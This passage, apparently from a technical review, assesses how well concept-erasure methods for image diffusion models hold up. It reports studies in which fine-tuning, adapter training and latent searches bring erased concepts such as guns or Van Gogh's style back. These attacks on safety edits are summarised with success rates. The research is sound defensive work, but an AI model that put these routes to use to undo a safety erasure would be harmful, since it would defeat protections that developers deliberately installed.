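UCE's stability is surprising because inverted latents bypass UCE so easily. But that stability doesn't extend to training that aims to restore the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning of this kind restored convincingly detailed versions of concepts erased with ESD and UCE.

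Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, models could generate erased objects that the prompt didn't ask for. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce one of the erased cars. This happened with ESD, UCE, MACE and one other method, but not with Scissorhands or SalUn. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, some of the erased concept returns whenever fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap with what the model was supposed to forget.

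ConceptPrune was not among their seven methods, and the most similar ones, Scissorhands and SalUn, don't leave the selected weights at zero. But a zero offers no special protection if fine-tuning updates the layer. For the feed-forward output $z'_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j$, the gradient of the training loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z'_i}\,h_j$$

The value of $W_{ij}$ does not appear directly on the right-hand side. If neuron $j$ is active for the new pictures, training can move a zeroed weight just as it moves its neighbours, unless the person training the model holds it at zero. The weight may not move back towards its old value, so we can't use this argument to predict how much of the concept would return.

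Fine-tuning on less closely related pictures seems to weaken the erasure less. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from models and then fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog. With DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a model a new subject, the basic success rate for guns rose from 2% to 24% for ESD and from 8% to 10% for UCE. Success rates with adversarial text rose more, from 20% to 51% for ESD and from 36% to 48% for UCE. They did not test any pruning or SAE methods.

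Their own method, SHACE, erases a concept without editing the 30 attention heads that ordinary fine-tuning changes least. With these heads protected, the basic rate rose by 6 points, compared with 34 when no heads were protected. However, it rose by only 2 points when they protected 30 random heads, and by 4 when they protected the 30 least stable ones. Protecting some heads clearly helps, but there is less evidence that their stability is the reason. Protecting random or unstable heads did leave the model far more open to adversarial text than protecting stable ones, both before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues concede that no method of this type can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it.

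A different group, Li and colleagues, included a pruned model in a test of deliberate retraining. In their paper on retraining selected layers, they erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, then trained a small add-on for each model on 2,000 pictures in his style generated with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before this training, 74.5% of ConceptPrune's pictures were free of the style. After a short training run, the share was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ConceptPrune, ESD, UCE and a fourth method. For the group's own method, CeFlune, it fell from 99% to 0%.

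The add-on worked through the attention layers, and all the original weights stayed frozen. The weights ConceptPrune had set to zero were therefore still zero when the style came back, so the model doesn't need them to produce images in Van Gogh's style. This doesn't show that the model retained the style after pruning, because a model that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work might also learn it from 2,000 examples.

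AdvUnlearn was the exception, with 72.5% of pictures still free of the style at the end, down from 92%. It edits the text encoder, which this training didn't change, so training that encoder might undo the erasure. Li and colleagues suggest that the style's quick return could be useful, since a developer's reasons for erasing a concept may change.

Someone who holds the weights can also bring back an erased concept without changing them. The same paper uses the erased model's weights to search for starting latents that restore the concept, guided by reference pictures and the original model's predictions. Averaged over six concepts, the search succeeded in 69% of cases against ConceptPrune, 94% against ESD, 86% against UCE and 61% against RECE. In a similar search over image inputs, the rates were 74%, 86%, 91% and 66%, respectively. Pruning did better in both tests than ESD and UCE, the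 two usual baselines, but worse than RECE, which edits the same cross-attention matrices as UCE.
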